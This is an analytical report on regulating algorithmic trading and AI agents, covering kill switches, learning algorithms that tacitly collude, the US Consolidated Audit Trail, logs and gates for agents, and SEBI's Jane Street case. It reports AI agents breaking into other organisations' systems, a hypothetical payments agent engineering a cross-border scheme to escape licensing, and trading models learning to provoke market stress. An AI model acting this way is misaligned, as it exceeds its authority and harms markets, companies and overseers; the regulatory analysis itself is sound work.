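Once the algorithm is running, checks on price, value, volume and the number of messages apply to every order. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, it must shut down until a designated employee restarts it. That rule would have addressed Knight's problem directly. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Each year the firm assesses its systems and tests them with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

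The kill function must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To cancel selectively, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Otherwise, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one algorithm. The function cannot reverse completed trades, so if Knight had used a kill function after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then.

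After share prices crashed in the Nordic countries in 2022, national regulators checked how firms applied these rules and found that practice varied. ESMA (2026) responded with non-binding guidance. It says that a limit a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and that traders must not avoid a hard block by splitting a large order. Firms should check the original order, each piece and the running total of the pieces. ESMA recommends that even optional warnings require a real action to dismiss, such as retyping the order.

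Under ESMA's guidance, if an EU firm uses an algorithm from a foreign company that has no EU licence, the EU firm alone must ensure that the algorithm complies. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

### The source code plan

In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures, proposed going further and inspecting the algorithms themselves. Its plan would have required some automated trading firms to register even though they held no customers' money. According to *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, registered firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep their source code in a repository that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena. A subpoena is a formal legal demand that a regulator normally issues as part of an investigation.

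The argument for inspecting code is that an examiner might find a dangerous function before it did any harm, whereas investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. The code would also show what a firm had told its program to do, which is hard to infer from the firm's orders alone.

Trading firms and exchanges objected that their code was valuable intellectual property. They also called the plan's detailed list of required controls too rigid, and argued that checks at several levels would duplicate one another. The CFTC revised the plan in 2016, but they still objected. In June 2020 it withdrew the plan by three votes to two (CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020)). Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, said the plan wrongly assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that the plan would have kept requiring the controls of 2015 as technology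 changed. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional", according to the futures industry's trade association, FIA.

The CFTC proposed a set of broad principles instead. Exchanges would have to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, and report significant ones, but could choose how. Tarbert argued that exchanges understand these risks better than the regulator does and share its interest in avoiding them. His argument is good when the risk is an accident, but much weaker when the risk is conduct that makes money for the firm and its exchange.

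Reading the source code might not have explained much about Knight's accident, since the new code was fine and the fault came from a server that lacked it. It explains even less about an algorithm that learns, because the program may be short and harmless while the algorithm's behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted in training.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Checking each firm separately also misses harm caused by interactions between firms' algorithms. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading algorithms had some information about an asset's true value. The algorithms learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

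Yang (2025) explains in a commentary on the paper that the algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and played the same trading game repeatedly. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the estimate after seeing the result.

As a simplified example of what they stood to gain, suppose that two traders know a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent.

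| Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 (competition) | 8 cents | $160 and $160 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 (both hold back) | 6 cents | $180 and $180 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 (one breaks ranks) | 7.5 cents | $202.50 and $135 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more. Dou and his co-authors found two ways in which algorithms keep holding back despite this incentive. In the first, called a price-trigger strategy, an algorithm holds back until the price suggests that another has traded aggressively, and then trades aggressively itself for a while. The threat of lower profits deters each algorithm from trading aggressively first. This works only in a market with little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms cannot infer from the price whether a rival has traded aggressively.

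In noisier markets, collusion came from a flaw in how the algorithms learned. If an algorithm loses money on a large trade through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of the profit from large trades, avoids them, and rarely discovers that the estimate is too low. If a large trade does well through good luck, the algorithm repeats it and soon corrects the overestimate. Over time, the algorithms give up too many aggressive strategies, which the researchers call "over-pruning", and settle on cautious ones that happen to be profitable for all of them.

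Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. He has a point about the legal meaning, since competition law generally looks for an agreement. But the harm does not depend on the word. In the example, the price rises by 6 cents instead of 8, so it reflects less of what the traders know, and whoever sells to them gets a worse price. The larger uncertainty is whether real trading systems, which are more complex and face changing competitors, would behave like programs in a repeated game.

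If they did, pre-trade checks would not help. Those checks screen for orders that are too large or too frequent, and these algorithms make their extra profit by trading less. Each algorithm would also pass its tests, because it behaves this way only in a market with others like it. Nobody would have a reason to press the kill switch either, because every firm would be making money.

### Regulators on AI agents

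Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones, including those that hold senior managers personally accountable. In its 2026 annual oversight report, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority the user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track and restrict what agents do. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, even if no human manager intended it.

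ESMA's 2026 guidance counts retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This may be the hardest requirement to meet with a language model, because the model's explanation of its own decision can be wrong.

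The advantage of these rules over the law outside finance is that they make clear who is responsible. The broker whose identifying code is on an order is responsible for it, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent made the decision. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, by contrast, nobody could say with confidence who was liable (Stan (2026), *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*).

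### A gate for the payments agent

Country A could make a licensed payments company answer for its agent in the same way. Every filing, new company or transfer of contracts would first have to pass a gate, a separate program that the agent cannot change. Most trading controls have a rough equivalent for such an agent.

| Control in trading | Version for the payments agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
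| Limit on the value of an order | Limit on customer money moved to affiliates each month | A slow move below the limit |
| Check on the total of all pieces of an order | Count all subsidiaries in A, B and C together | Companies that the group does not own |
| Shutdown after a set number of repeats | Stop after two new companies until a named person restarts the agent | A scheme that needs only one company |
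| New tests after a material change | Test again when the developer updates the model | A new scheme from the old model |
| Kill function | Cancel pending filings and end the agent's access to registries and bank accounts | Companies and contracts that already exist |

The check on totals would be especially useful if the agent split its service between B and C to avoid needing a licence, because both filings would have to pass the same gate. The agent's speed would not matter, since no filing could go out before passing.

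A named manager should have to approve any filing that would remove a licence requirement, and record why. This would make it easier to apply Partnoy's test of reasonable belief to a scheme that an agent devised, because the manager would have a belief about the scheme that a court could examine.

Citigroup's 711 warnings show how approval can become a formality. If the agent submits 300 filings a month and a proper review takes two hours, the company needs about four full-time reviewers. It would be tempted to hire one and let that person approve filings without properly reviewing them. Limiting how many proposals the agent may submit, as message limits do in trading, would keep the work manageable.

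The deeper difficulty is that trading firms and regulators both want to prevent accidents like Knight's, but the payments company profits when its agent finds a gap. Its manager may understand the scheme and approve it because it is lawful and saves money. Knight left its controls incomplete even though it stood to lose hundreds of millions, and a company that stands to gain would have even less reason to set its limits low.

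The market access rule deals with conflicting interests by putting the broker, not the client, in charge of the checks. The nearest equivalent here is a bank in A, which could refuse to send the shops' money to a foreign company until it had seen the approval and confirmed the company's licence status. But banks earn fees from payments companies, and they see the transfers but not the legal reasoning behind them. A would probably have to set the most important limits itself and fine banks that ignored them.

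A's authority would also not extend as far as the SEC's does. A could hold its licensed company responsible even if a subsidiary in B ran the agent, just as ESMA holds EU firms responsible for foreign suppliers' algorithms. But if the group gave up its licence in A and served the shops entirely from B, A could act only against its own shops and banks.

### Building the limit into the agent

A control built into an agent would go wherever the agent goes. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them to act, and argues that the law should place duties directly on agents. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws as written. They focus on high-stakes uses, such as government, and on core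 legal requirements, such as constitutional and criminal law.

Law-following agents would be a safeguard against some of the conduct in cross-border schemes. The cum-ex traders claimed refunds of tax that nobody had paid. A law-following agent should refuse to make such a claim, without needing a supervisor in every country or a manager willing to give up a profit.

But an agent can only refuse what it recognises as illegal. In 2007 lawyers and accountants were telling cum-ex investors that the trades were lawful, and the BGH did not settle the matter until 2021. An agent in 2007 would have had to predict that judgment. The models in the Shelter Check experiments did poorly on a simpler version of this task, accepting at least a third of the schemes that experts had deliberately broken. A developer could tell the agent to refuse whenever it is unsure, but then it would also refuse much ordinary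 tax and licensing work, where the law is often unclear.

The payments agent poses a different problem because its scheme is lawful in all three countries. An agent that always obeyed the law could carry it out, and might do so better than a careless one, because it would read each new rule closely to find out what was still allowed.

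## The Consolidated Audit Trail: recording every order in one place

A trading firm can stop one faulty algorithm only if it knows which orders the algorithm sent. Regulators investigating a whole market need to know where every firm's orders came from, and in 2010 they did not. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to explain that year's flash crash. The SEC responded by requiring a single database of every order and trade in US shares and share options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers completed it in 2024. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the rule that created the database and to run the database itself.

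### The records that existed in 2010

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (Federal Register, 2026) describes the records that investigators had to work with. FINRA kept one audit trail for shares, and a group of exchanges kept another for options. For most other questions, the SEC sent brokers requests called "blue sheets", after the colour of the original paper forms. Each source had its own format, and some had no identifiers in common, so staff could not always tell which records belonged together. Blue sheets covered only completed trades and left out every order that a trader had changed or cancelled.

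Cancelled orders matter because some manipulation consists mostly of them. In spoofing, a trader places large orders to sell, other traders expect the price to fall and sell too, and the spoofer buys from them at the lower price and cancels the large orders. On the day of the flash crash, Navinder Sarao was trading E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. US authorities did not charge him until April 2015, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed because his program had stopped several minutes before the steepest fall.

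A shared database would probably not have caught Sarao sooner. He traded on one exchange, CME, which had a record of every order he sent and had already questioned him about some of them. The authorities' difficulty was recognising the pattern. The slow reconstruction of the crash is better evidence for the CAT, because the records needed for it were scattered.

### Following one order

The CAT covers an order from when a customer places it until it trades or the customer cancels it. Everyone who handles the order has to report what they did. For example, if a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares, A passes the order to Broker B, and B splits it between two exchanges, then both brokers and both exchanges have to report.

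| Time | Who reports | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order | Order A1 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A1, route R1 |
| 10:00:00.025 | Broker B | Receives it | R1, order B1 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Broker B | Sends 600 shares to exchange X and 400 to exchange Y | B1, routes R2 and R3 |
| 10:00:00.031 | Exchange X | Fills 600 shares | R2 |
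| 10:00:00.450 | Exchange Y | Cancels 400 shares at B's request | R3 |

A and B both report R1, so the system can match A1 and B1 as the same order. R2 and R3 connect B1 to the two exchanges in the same way. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain", and once it is complete, the system gives all six events one common number. If B reports receiving R1 but A never reports sending it, the system detects the error and notifies the firms. Some trading firms want to drop part of this double reporting to save money, but that would make a single firm's mistakes harder to notice.

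Firms must report to the CAT by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and correct their errors by 8 a.m. on the third day. Regulators get the corrected and linked records by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. The CAT can therefore help explain a crash or a fraud but cannot stop one while it is happening.

### Clocks and customer numbers

Identifiers show the sequence of events within one order. To find out which of two unrelated traders acted first, investigators have to compare times from different clocks. Suppose one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and a second firm's is 50 milliseconds slow. If the second firm acts 90 milliseconds after the first, the records will show that it acted 10 milliseconds before the first.

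The SEC's November 2026 proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and clocks used only for manual events within one second. Firms would have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That is accurate enough for most investigations of people. But in the London trading races, the winner was typically only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. A 50-millisecond tolerance is at least 5,000 times too coarse to identify that winner from two firms' clocks. An exchange's own records are better for this because they rely on a single system.

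Investigators also need to know when orders at different brokers come from the same customer. Each broker converts a customer's Social Security or taxpayer number into a code and sends it to a separate, secure part of the CAT, which converts the code into a customer ID. The CAT never holds the Social Security number, but the same number always produces the same ID, so a person with accounts at three brokers has one ID.

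This works less well for foreigners. A customer who shows one broker a passport and another a national identity card may get two IDs, and the SEC has acknowledged that this could hide part of the customer's trading. Foreigners are also the people US investigators find hardest to question.

### Fourteen years from proposal to completion

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the database |
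| 11 July 2012 | The SEC adopts Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA to design it |
| 15 November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
| January 2017 | They choose a contractor, Thesys |
| November 2018 | Exchanges start to report, a year late |
| Early 2019 | The exchanges drop Thesys and hire a subsidiary of FINRA |
| June 2020 | Brokers start to report, in stages |
| September 2021 | FINRA retires its own audit trail for shares |
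| 15 July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the system is complete |

The SEC concedes that it did not expect the work after 2016 to take eight years. Part of the delay came from the failed contract, but the way the exchanges and FINRA governed the project probably added to it. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, and most exchanges belong to larger groups. FINRA complained in 2025 that four such groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers, who supply much of the data and pay much of the cost, have only an advisory committee.

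### What regulators have done with the data

In December 2022 the SEC charged an employee of a large asset manager and an associate with a $47 million front-running scheme. The employee allegedly told the associate about the manager's big orders in advance, and the associate traded first. The SEC said its staff had used the CAT to uncover the pattern, which required repeatedly matching the associate's trades with the asset manager's orders. SEC staff also used CAT data in their 2021 report on GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price soared that January. They found that the number of accounts trading the share each day rose from under 10,000 to almost 900,000 within the month. Both analyses would have been slow to do with blue sheets.

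The exchanges rely on the database too. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that it needs the customer IDs to do its job as a self-regulatory organisation, and FINRA (2026) argued that the CAT supports market integrity and benefits investors. But these supporters are also its main users, and a few successful cases do not show how many more frauds regulators now catch. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary. Without the CAT, no source would show orders across all the share and options markets, because FINRA's older system is gone.

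### Forecast and actual costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

The main miscalculation seems to have been the amount of data. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing cost by volume gives

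forecast: $55.8 million / 14.6 trillion = $3.8 million per trillion records

2025 budget at 2024 volume: $248 million / 154 trillion = $1.6 million per trillion records

On this rough comparison, each record costs less than half what the SEC expected, but there are more than ten times as many records. Much of the growth comes from options, where market makers' computers constantly update their prices. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

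The SEC has saved money by letting the exchanges delete market makers' options quotes after six months and all other records after three years. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. If an investigation took that long now, the CAT's records of the trading day in question could already have been deleted.

### Taking the names out

The original plan would have put the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of millions of investors into one database. Critics feared hackers, and some objected to the government collecting the information at all. A group of investors sued the SEC in Texas in 2024, arguing that it had no authority to watch everyone's trading without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

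The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. It extended this to the names, addresses and birth years of Americans in February 2025, and to those of foreigners and the names and addresses of companies in January 2026. It also allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already had.

Regulators can still see that one customer is behind orders at five brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is. Brokers normally have ten business days to answer such a request, known as a blue sheet. Blue sheets don't use the CAT's identifiers, so FINRA is considering a new request system. The extra privacy is worth the delay, since few investigations of this kind depend on learning a name the same day.

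### The court cases and the 2026 proposal

Exchanges and brokers were supposed to share the cost of the CAT. Under a plan that the SEC approved in 2023, the exchanges could pass their whole share on to brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta cancelled the plan in a case brought by the American Securities Association, a trade group. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share and had relied on an outdated analysis of the costs. The exchanges then kept the system running with reserves they had collected under the cancelled plan.

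The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved a replacement in March 2026. The exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee for each trade. The exchanges may not create a new fee to pass their third directly to their members, and they may not bill brokers after March 2028. The American Securities Association and others challenged the plan in the same court eight days after the approval.

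Citadel Securities (2025) raised a broader objection to the database itself, arguing that such a costly and far-reaching system needs clear authorisation from Congress, which the SEC has conceded it lacks. It also argued that the SEC had avoided Congress's control over spending by making the industry pay. The SEC replied that existing law gives it enough authority.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would own and operate the database with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would send it largely the same data as now. Legis1 reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027 and that the SEC has not said when it will decide. Earlier in 2026, Citadel, FINRA, several exchanges and SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, had supported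 congressional funding. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blamed the existing arrangement for large cost overruns.

Investors would probably still pay for the CAT, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which charge their members, who charge their customers. But the change would give the SEC, which decides what data to collect, a reason to care about the cost. It would also make the CAT depend on a yearly vote, and a Congress that disliked the SEC could underfund the agency's main source of evidence. Citadel's complaint about spending would largely disappear, but its complaint about authority might not, because approving a budget is not the same as passing a law that authorises the database.

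### Markets outside the database

The CAT would not have recorded the start of the flash crash or any of Sarao's orders, because both were in futures. If the crash happened today, SEC staff could trace the share orders within about a week, but they would still have to obtain CME's records and match them to their own.

Foreign trading is also missing from the CAT. A fund can buy shares in an American company on a foreign exchange, or sign a contract under which a foreign bank pays it whatever the share pays. If the bank then buys the share in New York to protect itself, the CAT lists the bank as the customer. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after building very large positions through such contracts with several banks, none of which knew the total.

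The CAT has gaps even in the markets it covers. Brokers sometimes combine several customers' orders into one large order. Until 2028, a broker does not have to connect the large order to the customers if the system that receives its orders has no direct link to the one that sends them out. Spoken offers on exchange trading floors are exempt until 2030.

### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

No government is known to keep a comparable record of what AI agents do. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discuss what one might contain. An agent identifier would let a bank, website or public registry recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent, and could include the names of the model, its developer and its user. An activity log would record what the agent received and did, including its use of tools, so that investigators could reconstruct events. They also warn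 that logs could expose private information, and that people who run agents on their own computers may be able to avoid such measures.

European trading law already has a simple version of the first idea. When an algorithm decides on a trade, the firm's report to its regulator must contain a code for that algorithm. The code is useful because the same report names the firm, which is responsible for what the algorithm does. An identifier for an AI agent would likewise need to be linked to a person or company that a court can reach.

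Experience with the CAT's data volume suggests that the company using an agent should keep most of the agent's log. An agent might read 5,000 pages and draft forty versions before it sends one form to a registry. A central database needs the form, the time and the identifiers, while the company can store the rest and hand it over on request, much as brokers now do with customers' names. To make later changes detectable, the company could send the regulator a daily "hash" of its log, a short code calculated from the file. Altering even one word of the file would change the code. A hash would not show what the company left out of the log, so the regulator would also need records from the registries and banks that the agent dealt with.

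A log of actions is better evidence than a model's account of its reasons, which can be wrong. If an agent looked up country B's seven-day exemption and formed a company there an hour later, an investigator can infer that it did so to use the exemption, whatever explanation the agent wrote down.

### Agents that copy and merge

Assigning an identifier to each agent requires deciding what counts as one agent, which isn't obvious. Suppose a company starts an agent, which makes twenty copies of itself to read twenty countries' laws. The copies report back, two of them combine their notes and continue as one, and the rest shut down. An identifier could refer to all of them as a single agent, to each of the twenty-one separately, or only to the model they all run on, which thousands of other customers also use.

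| What the identifier refers to | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model | Thousands of unrelated users have the same identifier |
| Each running copy | One task produces dozens of identifiers, most of which last minutes |
| The company and the task | The company can divide one task into several |

The CAT identifies customers and orders, so it avoids the similar difficulty of counting trading programs. When a broker splits or combines orders, the CAT links the new orders to the old ones. A record of agents could do the same by listing each copy with the number of the agent that created it, and each merged agent with the numbers of both its predecessors. An investigator could then trace any filing back to the company's original instruction without deciding how many agents had worked on it.

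The CAT still doesn't link all combined orders completely, fourteen years after the SEC adopted Rule 613. Agents can merge in less orderly ways. One agent might read another's notes in a shared folder and change its own plan, and nobody would record that as a merger. Applying legal limits, such as one pending notice at a time, to a whole group of companies is therefore safer than applying them to each agent, because a company could make a hundred agents.

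### What AI laws require companies to report

Governments can already demand reports of some AI incidents, but the definitions are narrow. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers disasters on the scale described in the first section, dangerous deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, and death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with, or loss of control over a model. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

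New York and Illinois have similar definitions in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and New York allows only 72 hours to report. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 showed that an agent can attack another company's computers without triggering a duty to report. The payments agent is even further from meeting the definitions, because it injures nobody, destroys nothing and does not deceive its developer. The laws also place the duty on the model's developer, who may not know what a customer's agent files in another country.

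There are practical reasons for narrow definitions. A small agency could not read a report on every agent that did something unexpected, and companies might stop looking for problems if each discovery created paperwork. Under a 2014 SEC rule, stock exchanges must tell the SEC about significant computer failures and break-ins immediately, but may report minor ones in a quarterly summary. A similar summary for AI agents could include unauthorised access that caused little damage. It still would not cover lawful filings, so the payments agent would require a different kind of record.

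### An audit trail for the payments agent

Each of the agent's filings looks ordinary to the official who receives it, and only someone who can combine the filings can see the scheme.

| What the agent does | What the recipient sees | What linked records would add |
|---|---|---|
| Forms a company in B | A new payments firm with a foreign owner | The owner holds a licence in A |
| Forms a company in C | Another new payments firm | It has a sister company in B, formed the same week |
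| Tells A that 400 shops are changing provider | A routine change of contract | The new providers belong to the old one and have no licence |
| Redirects the shops' money | A's banks see payments to new accounts abroad | The accounts belong to the two new companies |

Suppose A now requires any foreign company that handles more than 5% of A's online payments to hold a licence. The companies in B and C each handle 4%, so neither needs one. With linked records, A can see that both belong to one group that handles 8% in total, and can decide whether to count their shares together.

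A could create the links by requiring its licensed company to number every instruction it gives the agent and attach that number to every resulting filing, in any country. This would resemble the CAT's daisy chain, except that only the company would report, because B and C have no duty to confirm anything to A. The company might leave out a filing or present one plan as five unrelated instructions. A could check the company's reports against B's and C's company registers, if these are public, and against transfers recorded by A's own banks. The banks' records matter most because the agent cannot serve A's shops without moving the shops' money.

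Ownership would be the weak point. The CAT may give one foreign customer two IDs, and a group that held its company in C through a local lawyer could likewise appear as two unrelated owners. The hypothetical agent doesn't lie in its filings, but it could choose a country where filings have to name only the legal owner. A would need to agree with B and C on a common company number and on who counts as the real owner. That is a smaller request than changing their licensing rules, but a country that earns fees from secretive companies may refuse it too.

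Better records would shorten only the part of A's response lag spent noticing the scheme. Suppose A's 18-month lag consists of 12 months to notice the scheme and 6 to write a new rule and bring it into force. If linked records cut the time to notice to one month, the lag falls to 7 months. With a search time of one month, the share of time with a gap open falls from 95% to 7/(7 + 1), or 88%. If A needed only one month to change its rule, the same records would cut the share from 13/(13 + 1), or 93%, to 2/(2 + 1), or 67%.

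## Jane Street in India: one trading group, several legal entities

The US audit trail gives each customer a single number, but a group of companies can trade as several customers. In July 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused the US trading firm Jane Street of using four of its companies together to manipulate Indian share indices. Jane Street denies this, and no court or tribunal has yet decided who is right. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), includes SEBI's 105-page interim order, which has enough trading data to test parts of both sides' arguments.

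### Index options and expiry days

Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option on it gains value when the index rises above a set level, called the strike, and a put option gains value when the index falls below it. On its last day, called the expiry day, an option pays out according to the index's closing level. If the index closes at 46,000, a put with a strike of 47,000 pays 1,000 rupees and a call with the same strike pays nothing.

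Options are cheap on the day they expire, so they attract people who want to make a large bet with little money. In SEBI's example, one rupee of such options gives the same exposure as 100 rupees of shares. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's main shares. Measured by exposure to the index, options trading was 353 times as large as trading in the index's 12 shares.

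SEBI argues that this imbalance makes manipulation profitable. A trader who moves prices in the small share market also moves the index and the price of every option on it. The trader may lose money on the shares but can earn far more on the options.

### 17 January 2024

HDFC Bank had reported disappointing results the evening before, and Bank Nifty opened about 3% lower. The table shows the activity of Jane Street's companies through the day, in crore rupees (one crore is ten million). SEBI measures an options position by the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount from a small move in the index.

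| Time | Bank shares and futures | Index options | Bank Nifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 9:22 | Buy 572 | Add 8,751 of bets on a fall | Rises from 46,574 to 47,177 |
| 9:15 to 11:47 (whole morning) | Buy 4,370 | Add 32,115 of bets on a fall | Falls back after the early rise |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sell 5,372 | Close some positions and let others expire | Closes at 46,064 |
| Result | Loss of 62 | Profit of 735 | |

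Jane Street was by far the largest net buyer that morning. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the shares, though about 6% in HDFC Bank. SEBI alleges that it bought to hold the index up while it placed its options bets at good prices, and then sold to push the index down.

SEBI alleges the same pattern on 14 other expiry days. It also alleges that on six more, Jane Street traded heavily only towards the end of the day, to move the closing level in favour of its options. On 10 July 2024, for example, the group sold about 2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour and ended the day with 44,154 crore of options bets on a fall.

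### The Indian company

India requires registered foreign funds to take delivery of the shares they buy before selling them, so they cannot buy and sell the same shares in one day. The restriction does not cover futures and options, or apply to Indian companies. The Jane Street group included both registered foreign funds and Indian companies.

| Company | Status | Profit on index options | Profit on shares | Total profit |
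|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street Singapore | Foreign fund | 31,416 | 0 | 25,637 |
| Jane Street Asia Trading (Hong Kong) | Foreign fund | 7,650 | −1 | 6,930 |
| JSI Investments (Mumbai) | Indian company | 4,392 | −287 | 4,105 |
| JSI2 Investments (Mumbai) | Indian company | −169 | 0 | −169 |

The figures are in crore rupees and cover January 2023 to March 2025. The totals also include other products, mainly share futures, on which Jane Street Singapore lost heavily.

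JSI Investments made the same-day share trades, while the two foreign funds took large positions in futures and options. SEBI wrote that the Indian company apparently let the group carry out its scheme "without specifically flouting" the rules for foreign funds. This arrangement is regulatory arbitrage as the first section defines it, because the group got the economic effect of a trade that its foreign funds could not legally make. SEBI therefore relies on India's general bans on fraud and market manipulation, which apply to every company.

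Two facts make the Indian company look less like a tool built for the alleged scheme. Jane Street founded it in December 2020, almost three years before the first day on SEBI's list. The company also traded options itself, and earned about 15 times as much on them as it lost on shares. The group could still have used it later in the way SEBI describes.

### Arbitrage or manipulation

Jane Street describes its trading as ordinary index arbitrage. In an August 2024 letter to SEBI, it said such trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", which means reducing its exposure to movements in the index.

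An index arbitrageur compares the index with the level that options prices imply. Buying a put and selling a call with the same strike has almost the same effect as selling the index, so

implied index = strike + call price − put price

The options prices in SEBI's order make it possible to calculate this for the first minutes of 17 January, using the strike of 47,000.

| End of minute | Index, from share prices | Index implied by options | Difference |
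|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

Options were priced as if the index were 521 points higher than it was. An arbitrageur would have sold the index through options and bought the shares, as Jane Street did, which would have brought the two prices together. An arbitrageur would also have sold the shares later that day, because the options they offset expired at the close. SEBI's point that the share trades made no economic sense on their own is weak, because an arbitrageur would pair them with the options trades.

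But arbitrage does not explain the size of the options position. The two sides of an arbitrage should roughly balance, but over the morning Jane Street's options bets were more than seven times its purchases of shares and futures. If those purchases offset 4,370 crore of the options, a bet of about 27,700 crore on a falling index remained. Such a bet is lawful if the trader just thinks options buyers are too optimistic, but it becomes manipulation if the trader buys shares to keep the index up while placing it. The trades could look the same in both cases, so whether they were lawful depends largely on why Jane Street made them.

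SEBI infers the purpose from the trading data, and some of its statistics prove less than they seem to. It calculated that Jane Street's trades pushed ICICI Bank's share price up by 1,653 rupees that morning and everyone else's pushed it down by 1,659, though the share cost only about 990 rupees. The method adds up every small rise from one trade to the next, even if the price falls back a moment later. This shows that Jane Street was an eager buyer, but not how far the index would have moved without its trades.

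SEBI also chose almost all of the first 18 days from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. A hedge tends to lose money when the main position gains, so an honest hedger's best days would also show a small loss on shares and a large profit on options.

The late trading is harder to explain as arbitrage. On 15 May 2025 Jane Street bought about 7,400 crore of futures in the last two hours while adding options bets that the index would rise. Both positions gained from a rising index, so neither offset the other. Jane Street may have another explanation for these trades. In October 2026 SEBI told the appeal tribunal that the firm had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

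### The warning, the ban and the appeal

On 6 February 2025 NSE, acting on SEBI's instructions, sent a warning letter to Jane Street Singapore and JSI Investments. It told them to avoid large options positions and the suspected trading pattern, and to report to the exchange every day. Jane Street replied twice that month and, according to SEBI, promised to follow the rules. The three days of alleged manipulation in May 2025 came after these replies and involved a different index, the Nifty 50. On 15 May the group traded futures but not shares. SEBI saw this as an attempt to appear compliant, although the letter had mentioned both.

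The order of 3 July 2025 barred the four companies from trading in Indian securities and impounded 4,844 crore rupees, or about $570 million according to Fortune (2025). This sum was the group's whole options profit on the 21 days. SEBI did not estimate how much of it came from the alleged manipulation, and did not deduct losses on shares and futures.

SEBI acted before finishing its investigation because it feared the money would leave India. The two foreign funds had made more than ₹32,000 crore in 27 months, but in early 2025 the group's foreign funds held an average of only about ₹15,600 crore in the country. SEBI also made all four companies jointly liable, so it could collect the whole sum from any of them.

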